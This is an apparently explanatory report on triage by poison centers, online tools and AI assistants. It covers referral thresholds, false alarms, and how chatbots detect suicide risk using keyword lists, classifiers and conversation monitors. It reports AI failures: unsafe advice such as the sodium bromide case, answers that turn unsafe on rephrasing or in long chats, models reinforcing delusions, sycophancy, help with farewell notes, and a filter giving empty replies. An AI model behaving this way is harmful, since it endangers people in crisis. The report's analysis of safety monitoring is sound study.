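The Australian poison specialists interviewed for *Tele-triaging* (Koh, Wise and colleagues, 2025) didn't think a threshold could settle most difficult cases. "It's not like you can just look at a textbook," one said. The researchers interviewed 12 of the 31 specialists at the New South Wales center, which takes about half of all Australian poison calls, and gave them a written case about an older person in a care home who had taken the wrong heart medicine.

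The specialists wanted to know who would be watching the patient. A care home may have no registered nurse on duty overnight, so a resident who could safely stay there during the day might have to go to hospital at night. The specialists also considered the distance to the hospital and whether anyone had a blood pressure monitor. They were quicker to send patients to hospital if they had taken opioids, insulin or sedatives.

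Specialists also assessed the caller. A very anxious caller, or one with limited English, might misreport what happened or misunderstand the advice. Specialists summarized the story and checked it with the caller, and some thought the reliability of the account mattered at least as much as the poison. When they had doubts, they often chose the hospital over home care.

An earlier audit at the same center found that specialists gave different advice to older patients with similar exposures, and that more than half of the patients they referred to hospital had no symptoms at the time of the call. The interviews explain the referrals without symptoms well, since specialists were acting on what they expected to happen next, but they explain the differing advice less well. Some of the variation surely reflects details the records often left out, like the missing night nurse. But some may be inconsistency,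 since these specialists work without decision software, newer ones rely on the guidelines more than experienced ones do, and nobody compared how the patients fared.

### Calling back

A specialist who chooses home care can phone later and change the decision. If the girl in the example has started vomiting by the time the center calls that evening, she can still go to hospital. The specialist can therefore reasonably accept some uncertainty on the first call, as long as the follow-up call would leave enough time to treat the patient.

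The Upstate New York Poison Center's *Poison Annual Report* lists 33,466 outgoing calls in 2024, including follow-ups to hospitals and to patients at home. But in early 2015, US centers followed up only 30% of the cases in which someone had swallowed a single substance without suicidal intent and stayed where they were. In the other cases, safety depended on the caller knowing which symptoms to watch for and phoning again if they appeared.

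Most AI assistants wait for the user's next message. If an assistant tells a parent to watch a child at home, it receives no update unless the parent writes back, so recommending home care is riskier for an assistant than for a poison center.

### How many people stay at home

In 2024, the latest year with national figures, US poison centers handled 2,418,426 cases, of which 2,092,689 were human exposures and 285,736 were requests for information. Most of the others involved animals. An exposure means only that someone came into contact with something that might be poisonous. About 83% of the human exposures had at most a minor effect, and 66.6% of the patients stayed where they were without medical treatment.

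That last figure understates how often parents hear that a child can stay at home, because its denominator includes patients who were already in hospital when a doctor or nurse phoned for advice. Health care facilities accounted for 24% of cases, according to the centers' national association, America's Poison Centers (2026). Without those cases, the share managed at home would be roughly 88%. The Minnesota Regional Poison Center's *2025 Annual Report* gives a share of 93% for exposures that happened in homes.

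Many of these people would otherwise have gone to an emergency department. In Minnesota, 78% of callers would have sought emergency care if the center hadn't existed. Austin, Brooks and colleagues (2012), in *A Survey of Primary Care Offices*, asked 100 doctors' offices how they would handle typical poisoning calls if there were no poison center. The answers implied that 82.5% of the calls would go to 911 or an emergency department.

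Rutgers' *Calling the Poison Center Could Prevent Many ER Visits For Young Kids* reports on 348 children under six whose families went to New Jersey emergency departments without calling first. Toxicologists who reviewed the cases thought that about 65% could probably have stayed at home. Poison centers or their staff helped produce all of these estimates, and two are based on hypothetical questions, but they all indicate that the centers prevent many unnecessary hospital visits. They don't show how often a specialist keeps someone at home who should have gone to hospital.

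### A protocol without a specialist

webPOISONCONTROL is a free website and app that works through these questions with no specialist involved. It belongs to the National Capital Poison Center, which stopped taking calls in March 2025 and now helps people only online. More than 1.2 million people have used it.

A webPOISONCONTROL user types in the product, scans its barcode or enters the code printed on a pill, and then gives the route of exposure, amount, age, weight, symptoms and time since the exposure. Half of users finish within 2.3 minutes, according to the National Capital Poison Center's *About webPOISONCONTROL*. The software then applies one or more of over 3,000 algorithms, each written by toxicologists for a particular ingredient. An algorithm contains a dose threshold, lists of symptoms to expect and symptoms that need attention, and a time after which serious effects are unlikely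 to begin. There are also rules for unknown amounts and weights. The software recommends staying at home, going to an emergency department or calling a poison center.

The tool refers a case to a specialist by phone instead of assessing it if the person is pregnant, is thinking of self-harm, is younger than six months or older than 79, or has taken more than one substance. It would therefore have given the pregnant woman in the Rutgers case the same phone number that the AI platform gave her.

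Users who leave an email address get follow-up messages at times that depend on the substance. The messages link to questions about what the users did and what symptoms have developed, and the answers can change the recommendation.

In *webPOISONCONTROL*, Litovitz, Benson and Smolinske (2016) analyzed the first 9,256 cases handled by the automated tool of the same name, when it accepted only people who had swallowed something and had no symptoms. The tool advised 73.3% of users to stay at home, 24.5% to call a poison center and 2.1% to go to an emergency department. Toxicologists checked every case and found no errors in the calculations. The tool's thresholds were often lower for the public than for poison center staff using the same algorithms, so it was more cautious than a specialist would have been.

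Of the 6,787 people advised to stay at home, 2,118 gave follow-up information. None reported a life-threatening effect or a death, and 82.3% had no effects. The tool changed its advice in 26 cases, referring 21 people to a poison center and five to an emergency department. Two patients were admitted to hospital, one of them an eight-year-old with a racing heart after taking an ADHD drug.

Litovitz and colleagues conclude that the tool is safe, a slightly stronger claim than their evidence supports. With no serious outcomes in 2,118 cases, the true rate of serious outcomes could be as high as about 1 in 700. This estimate assumes the people who replied had similar outcomes to the 69% who didn't, but a parent in a hospital may be less likely to answer an email. Telephone centers have the same problem, since they follow up a similar share of their home cases. The National Capital Poison Center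 owns the tool and supported Litovitz and colleagues.

Nearly 8% of users entered their case again with a slightly different dose or some other small change. The form could not take questions such as "What if he had swallowed twice as much?", although the screen showed the phone number of someone who could answer them. People who do this may well ask a chatbot instead.

### The same 800 cases, three ways

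A poster at a 2026 toxicology conference compared webPOISONCONTROL with PoisonHelp, a simpler online tool from America's Poison Centers, and with the decisions of a poison call center. Both tools are fixed algorithms. In *AI Medical Diagnosis*, the association says PoisonHelp differs from ChatGPT because experts write and review PoisonHelp's recommendations. PoisonHelp uses the person's age and whether they have symptoms, but not their weight, the amount of the substance or what the symptoms are.

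In *How Well do Online Triage Systems Agree with a Poison Control Call Center?*, Chary, Reid and Litovitz (2026) entered 800 low-risk cases from one site into both tools.

| Online recommendation | Call center chose home (740 cases) | Call center chose hospital (60 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| webPOISONCONTROL: home | 496 | 3 |
| webPOISONCONTROL: emergency department | 9 | 5 |
| webPOISONCONTROL: call a poison center | 235 | 52 |
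| PoisonHelp: home | 137 | 1 |
| PoisonHelp: call a poison center | 603 | 59 |

If we treat advice to call as a positive result and the call center's decision as correct, webPOISONCONTROL had a sensitivity of 95% and PoisonHelp 98%. But PoisonHelp achieved this by telling 83% of all users to call, and its specificity was 19%, compared with 67% for webPOISONCONTROL. The difference presumably comes from the questions in each tool, because a tool can seldom rule out a harmful dose without information on how much the child swallowed.

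The details of the missed cases make them less worrying. webPOISONCONTROL advised home care in three of them. Chary and colleagues judged that the call center had been too cautious in two of those, and the third involved a psychiatric evaluation that wasn't urgent. PoisonHelp missed one case, a toddler who had swallowed an object. An X-ray showed the object low in the abdomen, and doctors sent the child home.

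The poster also reports Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. webPOISONCONTROL scored 0.22 and PoisonHelp 0.03. These scores are misleadingly low as a guide to safety, because poison centers never advise callers to call a poison center, so a tool that gives that advice is always counted as disagreeing with them.

These were the easy cases, because the study excluded 474 of the 1,274 cases screened, including 135 involving self-harm, 96 involving several substances and 152 in which the patient was already on the way to hospital. Toxicologists entered the details, and a frightened parent would make more mistakes. The poster's contact address also belongs to the owner of webPOISONCONTROL, the tool that looked more useful in the comparison.

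### Language models on poisoning cases

Language models have done well in toxicology tests for some time. In *Assessing the Performance of ChatGPT in Medical Toxicology Through Simulated Case Scenarios* (2024), Altundağ, Korkut and colleagues gave GPT-4o ten cases, and it passed nine. Its average score rose from 91% to 97% on a second test, and the researchers suggested that ChatGPT could become a new kind of poison information center. The 2025 review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Emergency Toxicology* cites studies in which readers often couldn't tell ChatGPT's answers from those of toxicologists.

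*Comparative Accuracy of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Complex Toxic Exposures* (Brown, Schwab and colleagues, May 2026) gave seven models a harder test of 25 short written cases, which a faculty panel had picked for being complex or rare. Perplexity, Gemini and OpenEvidence (a search tool for doctors) each diagnosed 96% of the cases correctly, and the other four models scored between 88% and 92%. With so few cases, the best and worst models were only two diagnoses apart, and the difference was not statistically significant.

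The models did nearly as well on treatment, giving acceptable initial plans in 84% to 100% of cases. The researchers noted that DeepSeek and Gemini were more prone to making unsupported recommendations, and that GPT-4 sometimes gave specific drug doses or antidote details that a doctor would need to check. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4, so that last problem may not apply to the models people use today.

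These results are impressive, but they leave out most of what a poison specialist does. Each vignette described a patient, and the model had to name the poison. On a typical call, the caller already knows the poison and needs to decide whether to go to the hospital. Complex and rare cases also aren't a good test of whether a model sends too many healthy toddlers to the hospital.

### Can an assistant evaluate an exposure?

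Craig Smollin, medical director of the California Poison Control System's San Francisco division, said in Lassen News' *California Poison Control System warns* that AI assistants can explain what a substance is but "can't safely evaluate an exposure," because the risk depends on age, weight, dose, timing and the exact product.

But webPOISONCONTROL asks for all of those facts and settles most of its cases without a human, so Smollin's reason shows only that software shouldn't answer before it has the facts. Drummond says in *Instead of AI, Try Poison Control*, an article from the University of Virginia health system, that some AI models ask whether the patient is a child or an adult, but not reliably. She cites no test of this, and developers are now training models to ask follow-up questions.

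Drummond describes people who were harmed. One man in Japan ate wild mushrooms that an AI had told him were edible, and another in Washington state got bromide poisoning after replacing his table salt with sodium bromide on ChatGPT's advice. These cases show that assistants can make dangerous mistakes, but we can't tell how often without knowing how many people asked similar questions and got good answers.

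Smollin's other, more convincing warning is that a chatbot may start with good advice and then give unsafe answers when the user rephrases the question. webPOISONCONTROL applies the same threshold however often a user tries again, and toxicologists audit the cases the next day. A language model writes a new answer each time, so a user who badly wants to hear that a dose is safe may eventually get that answer.

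Poison centers have a stake in this question. Reported exposures per capita fell 27% between 2004 and 2023, which the National Capital Poison Center attributes largely to people looking for answers online. Most US centers are also short of money. This is a reason to want evidence for their warnings, but it doesn't make the warnings wrong, and AI companies have the opposite interest.

Smollin's claim is reasonable if it means that nobody has shown an assistant evaluating an exposure safely, but the evidence so far doesn't support the stronger claim that no assistant ever could. A better test would start with a vague message from a worried parent, let the assistant ask its own questions, and compare its final recommendation with a specialist's. Good cases to start with would be the 800 in the poster and the 231 excluded for self-harm or multiple substances. In those 231, the assistant should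 stop calculating and hand the person over.

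## Weighing missed emergencies against false alarms

PoisonHelp, the simpler of the two online poisoning tools, missed almost no hospital cases, but only because it told most users to phone a poison center. An AI assistant that refers people to help more readily will likewise miss fewer emergencies but raise more false alarms. How readily it should refer them depends on how likely an emergency is and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

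### When to refer

Suppose an assistant estimates that a message has probability *p* of involving an emergency. Let F be the harm from a false alarm and M the harm from a miss, counting fear, injury, and lost time and money.

If the assistant refers the person, it makes a mistake only when there is no emergency, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × F. If it doesn't refer them, the expected cost is *p* × M. Referring is better when

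(1 − *p*) × F < *p* × M

Adding *p* × F to both sides gives F < *p* × (F + M), so the assistant should refer when

***p* > F / (F + M)**

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the assistant should refer people when the chance of an emergency is above 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. For 1,000 messages that each have a 1% chance of being an emergency, referring everyone would cause about 990 false alarms. Referring nobody would cause about 10 misses, which are as bad as 990 false alarms. At 2% the assistant should clearly refer, even though 98 of every 100 people it referred would be fine.

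Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a more general version of this rule, in which M is how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to catch it. This can be much smaller than the harm the emergency does. If help could no longer change the outcome, M would be zero and a referral would never be worthwhile.

*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that causes a side effect as bad as a heart attack in 1% of the people who take it. If the drug prevents a tenth of heart attacks, it is worth giving to people whose risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If it prevents a fifth, the threshold falls to 5%. Similarly, an assistant should refer people more readily to a service that helps them more.

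Nobody can measure the ratio of M to F exactly, but researchers can ask doctors how many needless referrals they would accept for each real case. Harskamp, van Peet and colleagues (2018), in *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice*, asked 313 Dutch family doctors this about acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or the unstable angina that can precede one). The most common answer was 10 to 25, and three-quarters would accept no more than 50. If we treat these answers as ratios of M to F, 10 to 25 needless referrals give a threshold between 4% and 9%, and 50 give about 2%. This conversion is rough because the doctors were thinking of the average across all their referrals, while the threshold applies to the least worrying patient they would refer.

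Most of the doctors wanted the risk of missing a case to be between 0.1% and 1% in patients without typical symptoms. Harskamp and colleagues think that doctors relying on their own judgment could get that risk below 1% only by referring nearly everyone.

Telephone triage for chest pain in the Netherlands already comes close to that. Manten, Melessen and colleagues (2026), in *Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score for telephone triage*, followed 280 people who had phoned an out-of-hours clinic. The standard protocol rated 82.5% of them as urgent, including 35 of the 36 who had a major event such as a heart attack within six weeks and 196 of the 244 who did not. A simpler five-item score would have raised 20 fewer false alarms but missed three more major events. By the formula, switching makes sense only if a miss is less than about seven times as bad as a false alarm, and most of the doctors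 in the survey put the ratio for heart attacks higher than that. But the comparison depends on three patients, so the true threshold could be quite different.

### Why most alarms are false

A detector can be right about nearly every call and still raise mostly false alarms. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are true emergencies, depends on the base rate as well as on the detector:

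**positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]**

The top of the fraction is the true alarms and the bottom is all the alarms.

Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, tested a detector on recordings of 108,607 emergency calls to the Copenhagen dispatch center in 2014, of which 918 concerned a cardiac arrest. The program, built by the Danish company Corti, converts call audio to text and then predicts whether the patient is in cardiac arrest. The researchers labeled the training recordings using a national registry and tested the program on recordings not used in training. It detected 84.1% of the cardiac arrests (sensitivity) and correctly classified 97.3% of the other calls (specificity).

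- True alarms: 84.1% of 918 = 772
- False alarms: 2.7% of 107,689 = about 2,908
- Positive predictive value: 772 ÷ (772 + 2,908) = 21%

Only about one alarm in five was for a real cardiac arrest. There were 117 other calls for every arrest, so false alarms outnumbered true ones even though the error rate on those calls was small.

The human dispatchers had lower sensitivity (72.5%) and higher specificity (98.8%). The last column of the table shows a hypothetical case with the same program and number of calls, but with cardiac arrests ten times rarer.

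| | Dispatchers | Program | Program, if arrests were ten times rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests | 918 | 918 | 92 |
| Arrests recognized | 665 | 772 | 77 |
| False alarms | about 1,300 | about 2,900 | about 2,900 |
| Share of alarms that were real | 33% | 21% | 2.6% |

The program recognized 107 more arrests than the dispatchers and raised roughly 1,600 more false alarms, or about 15 for each extra arrest. That looks like a good trade, since a missed arrest is usually fatal and unnecessary chest compressions seldom do serious harm. But the comparison somewhat favors the program, because its results came after the whole call had ended. The dispatchers' specificity is also approximate, because the researchers identified the dispatchers' false alarms by searching the dispatch logs for words such as "lifeless."

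In the illustration, the program is as accurate as before, but only about one alarm in 39 is real. Some emergencies are even rarer among chatbot messages. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that base rate, if a detector had the Copenhagen program's sensitivity and specificity, about one flag in 65 would be real. If both figures rose to 99%, about one in 21 would be. With the program's sensitivity, specificity would have to be about 99.96% for half the flags to be real.

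OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. It also warns that its estimates could change significantly, because the events are so rare that small differences in measurement can greatly affect the results.

A flag can be useful even if its positive predictive value is low. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, acting on flags that are right 2.6% of the time still does less harm, on average, than ignoring them.

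The referral rule needs realistic probabilities, though, and a detector's can become wrong when developers move it to a new setting. Elkan gives a formula for correcting them when only the base rate has changed. Suppose a program calibrated on Copenhagen's calls gives one call a 50% chance of being a cardiac arrest. If arrests were ten times rarer, the same evidence would imply a chance of only about 9%. A developer who didn't make this correction would refer far too many people. Underestimating risk is more dangerous. As Vickers and colleagues point out, dividing every prediction by ten would leave the ranking of patients unchanged, but someone with a 40% risk of cancer would hear that it was 4% and might decline a biopsy.

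### An accurate alert that changed little

The Copenhagen researchers then showed the program's alerts to dispatchers during live calls. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomized trial that ran from September 2018 to December 2019. The program updated its estimate of the probability of cardiac arrest every second, and when the estimate passed a fixed threshold, a conspicuous alert could appear on the dispatcher's main screen. Dispatchers were free to ignore the alert, but those who accepted it were supposed to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor immediately.

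The program processed 169,049 calls and flagged 5,847, of which 5,242 were eligible for the trial. A computer randomly split these into two groups. Dispatchers saw the alert in 2,581 calls, and the system recorded the alert but hid it in the other 2,661. The researchers then excluded 4,588 calls, nearly all of them false alarms, which left 654 confirmed arrests.

| | Alert shown (318 arrests) | Alert hidden (336 arrests) |
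|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognized the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher started resuscitation instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of these differences was statistically significant, even though the program did as well as it had on the old recordings and detected more arrests than the dispatchers. Across all 1,110 arrests in the calls it processed, its sensitivity was 85.0%, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers.

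In the group that saw alerts, dispatchers failed to recognize 22 arrests despite an alert for each one. If dispatchers in both groups had seen and obeyed every alert, they would have recognized 54 more arrests. They would also have sent 1,519 (2.7%) more ambulances with lights and sirens, about 28 for each additional arrest recognized.

Blomberg and colleagues attribute the result mainly to dispatchers not acting on the alerts, and say in hindsight that they should have given dispatchers more training. They also think dispatchers needed more confidence in the program, and they recommend improving its specificity, which seems sensible because 82% of the alerts dispatchers saw were false. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* adds that the program did not explain its predictions, so dispatchers could not check what had set off an alert. The same dispatchers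 also handled calls in both groups, so they may have learned from the alerts and become better at recognizing arrests without them, which would have hidden some of the benefit. The trial did not test any of these explanations separately.

The design of the trial also left little room for improvement. Dispatchers recognized 90.5% of the arrests when the alert was hidden, so following every alert could have raised recognition by only 9.5 percentage points, yet the researchers had chosen a sample size to detect a difference of 10. Recognition was high because the trial included only arrests that the program had flagged, and dispatchers recognize most of those anyway. The published counts are consistent with an effect anywhere from about 2 points worse to 7 points better, so the trial doesn't show that alerts are useless.

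An alert also can't help if the program misses the same arrests as the dispatcher. In the 2019 study, the program caught fewer than half of the arrests that dispatchers had missed. ILCOR's *BLS 2102 Optimization of DA-Recognition of OHCA Data Table*, an evidence summary from an international resuscitation committee, describes a later study of the program's misses. In 31% of them the caller reported a different condition, in 28% the caller said the patient was breathing normally, and in 23% there was a language barrier. These are much the same problems that mislead dispatchers.

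An AI assistant can show someone a phone number without a dispatcher's agreement. But the person still has to call it, and may be no more willing to act on an alert than the dispatchers were.

### What false alarms cost

Chest pain provides the best evidence that false alarms are expensive. *Scoring systems for the triage and assessment of short-term cardiovascular risk* reports that 8 to 10 million people a year go to US emergency departments with acute chest pain. Evaluating them costs an estimated $10 to $13 billion, and fewer than 10% have acute coronary syndrome. Most emergency doctors want to miss fewer than 1% of cases, and this contributes to unnecessary tests and invasive procedures, some of which injure patients. Many patients without the syndrome still had good reason to go, so we can't count all of that money as the cost of false alarms.

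There is no comparable evidence on whether chatbots make emergency departments more crowded. They could, because so many people use them. Each week, 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions. If it wrongly told 1% of them to go to an emergency department, and one in ten of those people went, that would cause 300,000 needless visits a week worldwide. Both percentages are invented to illustrate how an error rate that looks small in a test could matter to hospitals.

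False alarms may also frighten users needlessly, but these studies did not measure that. A false alarm can also lead the assistant to withhold a useful answer, a problem known as over-refusal.

False alarms about suicide can do more serious harm if they lead to force. *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025), a post on the New York Federal Reserve's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, describes a study of involuntary psychiatric hospitalization in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Patients saw whichever emergency doctor was free next, and some doctors hospitalized 64% of the people they evaluated while others hospitalized 93%. The researchers used this near-random assignment to estimate the effect of hospitalization on the patients whom some doctors would have hospitalized and others released, about 43% of the total. For these patients, hospitalization raised the risk of death by suicide or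 overdose within three months by 1.0 percentage point, from a baseline of 1.1%. Their earnings also fell, and more of them used homeless shelters for the first time.

The study covers only one county and provides no evidence about patients whom every doctor would have hospitalized. Showing a helpline number in a chat window is also very different from involuntary hospitalization. But the result is a strong reason for caution about any system that sends police or an ambulance to a user who has not asked for them.

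The evidence that false alarms teach people to ignore warnings is indirect. The Copenhagen dispatchers disregarded some correct alerts after seeing many false ones, but nobody established that the false alerts were the reason. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024) warn in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* that frequent false positives could cause "alarm fatigue" among clinicians, but they cite no measurement of it. Chatbot users may also react differently from professionals who see alerts every day.

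It is even less clear whether false alarms make people hide their symptoms. Someone who mentioned feeling hopeless and got a list of emergency numbers might well be less open next time. *Psychiatry in the Digital Age* notes that patients often conceal or deny suicidal thoughts before an attempt, but this doesn't show that earlier false alarms made them do so. Researchers could test this by comparing what users later disclose after a false alarm with what they disclose after an ordinary reply.

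Some flags may barely affect users. OpenAI tested "safety summaries," which are meant to help ChatGPT recognize risk that becomes clear only over time. In its internal tests, users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries. A flag that only helps the model recognize risk can therefore have a much lower threshold than one that interrupts the conversation.

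### Why one threshold isn't enough

For a suspected heart attack, quick treatment can save a life, so M is large. F is also substantial, because the usual referral is to an ambulance or an emergency department. The Dutch doctors' answers suggest a threshold of a few percent, at least for patients who would otherwise see a family doctor.

For a suspected poisoning, the assistant can refer the person to a poison center first. A needless call takes only a few minutes, so F is very small. If a missed poisoning were 1,000 times as bad as a needless call, the threshold would be about 0.1%. The specialist can then apply a higher threshold before sending anyone to hospital.

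Suicidal thoughts are harder because, unless the person says they are about to act, the assistant has to predict what they will do. Such predictions are poor even when clinicians have full medical records. *Pokorny's complaint* (Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017) describes a 1983 study in which 96.3% of the high-risk predictions were false positives and more than half of the suicides were in the low-risk group. A recent model for US veterans leaving psychiatric hospitals does better, but most of its high-risk predictions are also false positives. According to *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization*, the 5% of patients with the highest predicted risk included 41% of those who died by suicide within a week, but only about 0.19% of the people in that group died.

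Nielssen and colleagues conclude that services should stop basing prevention on risk assessment and try to give every patient adequate care. Seyedsalehi and Fazel disagree, arguing that a low positive predictive value can be acceptable if the response is cheap and harmless. They cite an economic analysis of US primary care, which found that safety planning with follow-up calls would be cost-effective if just 0.8% of flagged patients later attempted suicide. For cognitive behavioral therapy, which takes more resources, the figure was 1.7%. Fazel helped develop one of the prediction tools they defend, but their argument about costs follows from the referral rule.

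For an AI assistant, the two positions lead to similar advice about crisis lines. Giving the number has so little downside that the assistant can offer it to almost anyone who talks about wanting to die, without trying to predict who will attempt suicide.

Sending police or seeking involuntary hospitalization is different because it can make the person worse off. If intervening in an emergency is worse for the person than missing it, M is negative, and no probability of an emergency is high enough to justify intervening. The Allegheny results suggest that this may be true of involuntary hospitalization when doctors disagree about whether a patient needs it.

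## How assistants detect a crisis in a conversation

The rule for when to refer someone starts from the probability of an emergency, which an assistant has to estimate from what people type. Developers can search each message for certain words, run a separate program on it, rely on the model that writes the answers, or track the whole conversation. Most of what OpenAI has published on this concerns suicide and other mental health crises.

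### Keyword lists

A keyword list takes the text of one message and gives a yes or a no, depending on whether the message contains a word or phrase on the list. Suppose an assistant receives these three messages from different people:

- "I want to kill myself."
- "My class is reading *Romeo and Juliet*. Why does Romeo kill himself?"
- "I found a home for the dog and paid my sister back. I feel calm for the first time in months."

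A keyword list containing "kill myself" catches a direct statement of suicidal intent. Adding "kill himself" lets it also catch a mother writing about her son, but then it flags a homework question that uses the same phrase. Neither phrase catches a message from someone who has settled their debts and given away their dog. The writer may just have had a good week, but these actions can also be signs that someone is preparing to die.

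Keyword lists are fast and take little compute, and a developer can see exactly what will trigger them. But they don't catch misspellings, slang or other languages. They also match words regardless of what happened, much like the dispatcher who hears "fell" and opens the protocol for falls. A list can serve as a backstop for the most explicit messages, but it is a poor choice as the only detector.

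### A classifier on each message

A classifier is a model that has learned from labeled examples to sort text into categories. In crisis detection, it usually takes a single message and outputs a score. The developer chooses the score that triggers a response, such as a crisis banner, which is a fixed notice with helpline details. Because a classifier learns from whole sentences, it can learn to distinguish a question about Romeo's suicide from a user asking for help in a crisis.

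A classifier can also check the assistant's reply. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) explains that the company's classifiers block replies that go against the model's safety training, with stronger protections for minors and people who haven't logged in. The system let through some replies it should have blocked, usually because the classifier underestimated how severe the content was. OpenAI said it was adjusting the thresholds.

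In a statement for Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk*, Anthropic, which makes Claude, said it has also invested in classifiers that look for signs of a crisis and offer help immediately. Google mentioned its long experience providing crisis support in its statement for the same story but didn't describe a detector. Neither statement included error rates.

Adjusting a classifier's threshold trades missed cases for false alarms, which doesn't help much if the classifier is reacting to the wrong thing. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, and one had a filter that sometimes returned an empty reply. The filter did this in 34.2% of the conversations in which the user was becoming more agitated, but in only 0.8% of those in which the user was planning suicide. Making this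 filter more sensitive would probably block replies to many more agitated users before it caught most of those planning suicide.

An empty reply is about the worst result a detector could produce, because the person gets neither an answer nor a phone number. Yet it would get full credit on a test that counts every refusal as a success.

A classifier that reads one message at a time can also miss a danger that builds up slowly, as it did for Scott Winters, the Florida pastor with blood clots.

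### The answering model's own judgment

The model that writes the reply normally receives the earlier messages in the conversation. It may output only the reply, with no separate flag to count or check. The reply is then the only evidence of whether the model recognized a crisis.

Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with empathy. It also trains them to direct people who express suicidal intent to a helpline, and describes this logic as "built into model behavior." This means the model has learned to give the helpline's number, but training doesn't guarantee that it will.

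This design handles indirect wording best, because the model can ask a question. For example, it could ask someone who writes about the dog and the repaid debt what has changed. The model also has to judge how serious the risk is, and models have done this inconsistently. The news site PsyPost reported that in a study by RAND, a nonprofit research organization, chatbots agreed with experts about questions of very low and very high risk, but answers to questions in between differed widely among chatbots.

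Fiction is harder for a model to handle than the Romeo example suggests, because a person can put their own situation into a story. In August 2026 Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behavior, published a large test of this and other problems. Its researchers built 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and designed many of them to be difficult cases. The simulated users held more than 50,000 conversations with 77 variants of models released between May 2024 and July 2026. Automated judges scored each conversation for 14 behaviors that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymized information about how real users talk about mental health, which made the simulations more realistic.

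The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they directed people to human support more often than older ones did. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 did so in 69% to 82%.

Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the person's situation as a practical task. Recent models still helped with creative writing about suicide when details suggested that the story was about the user, and they sometimes helped write farewell notes. "Models aren't great at detecting that, and they'll still help with the task," Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios. A model might urge the user to seek support and supply the requested text in the same reply, and a detector that only checked for a helpline number would pass that reply.

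Transluce rightly calls creative writing a gray area. Many people write about suicide without being in danger, and a model that refused them all would be useless to novelists writing about the subject. The researchers deliberately included many hard cases, so their rates don't measure frequency in ordinary use.

### Following the whole conversation

A monitor can take one or more whole conversations as input and produce a running score or a short note. The Copenhagen program worked like this on telephone calls. Such a monitor can detect a danger that builds slowly, even if no single message looks alarming.

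In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer. ChatGPT might correctly give a hotline number when someone first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its training should have prevented. By October, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable on a set of long conversations it had chosen because they were likely to cause failures.

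Seven months later, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described two further changes. The company trained ChatGPT to pay more attention to warning signs earlier in a conversation, and it added the safety summaries, which carry information from one conversation to another.

A separate model writes these summaries as short factual notes. Suppose someone tells ChatGPT on Monday that they don't expect to be alive by the summer, and on Thursday asks in a new chat for help with a letter to their children. The request looks harmless on its own, but a note about Monday's conversation could lead ChatGPT to ask how they are. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

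In OpenAI's tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide or self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. In tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, they improved by 39% and 52%, respectively. OpenAI doesn't give the rates before and after, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%.

The company also scored the notes in more than 4,000 evaluations. The notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score is worth watching because a mistake in a note can affect later conversations in which the user never said anything worrying.

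These notes wouldn't have helped Winters. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI says it may add biology and cybersecurity. Physical illness isn't among these areas, although detecting one that emerges over five weeks of messages is much the same problem.

Outside tests also suggest that assistants still struggle to detect risk that builds slowly. The company Mpathic tested six major models and found that they mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide but struggled when the risk was subtle or emerged over a long conversation, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). Rein and colleagues had trained testers hold 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each with a lightweight Google model, gemini-3.1-flash-lite. The testers recorded at least one serious fault in 18 of them, most often sycophancy. They were trying to cause failures,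 so this rate does not represent ordinary use.

Rein and colleagues also asked clinicians to judge the safety of shorter conversations turn by turn. The clinicians agreed reasonably well about the final reply, with a kappa of 0.64, but on individual turns their kappa was about 0.03, hardly better than chance. The researchers dropped the measure. Anyone building a monitor will face the same difficulty, because the monitor has to raise the alarm at a particular moment and experts may not agree on when that is.

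### A router at a physics laboratory

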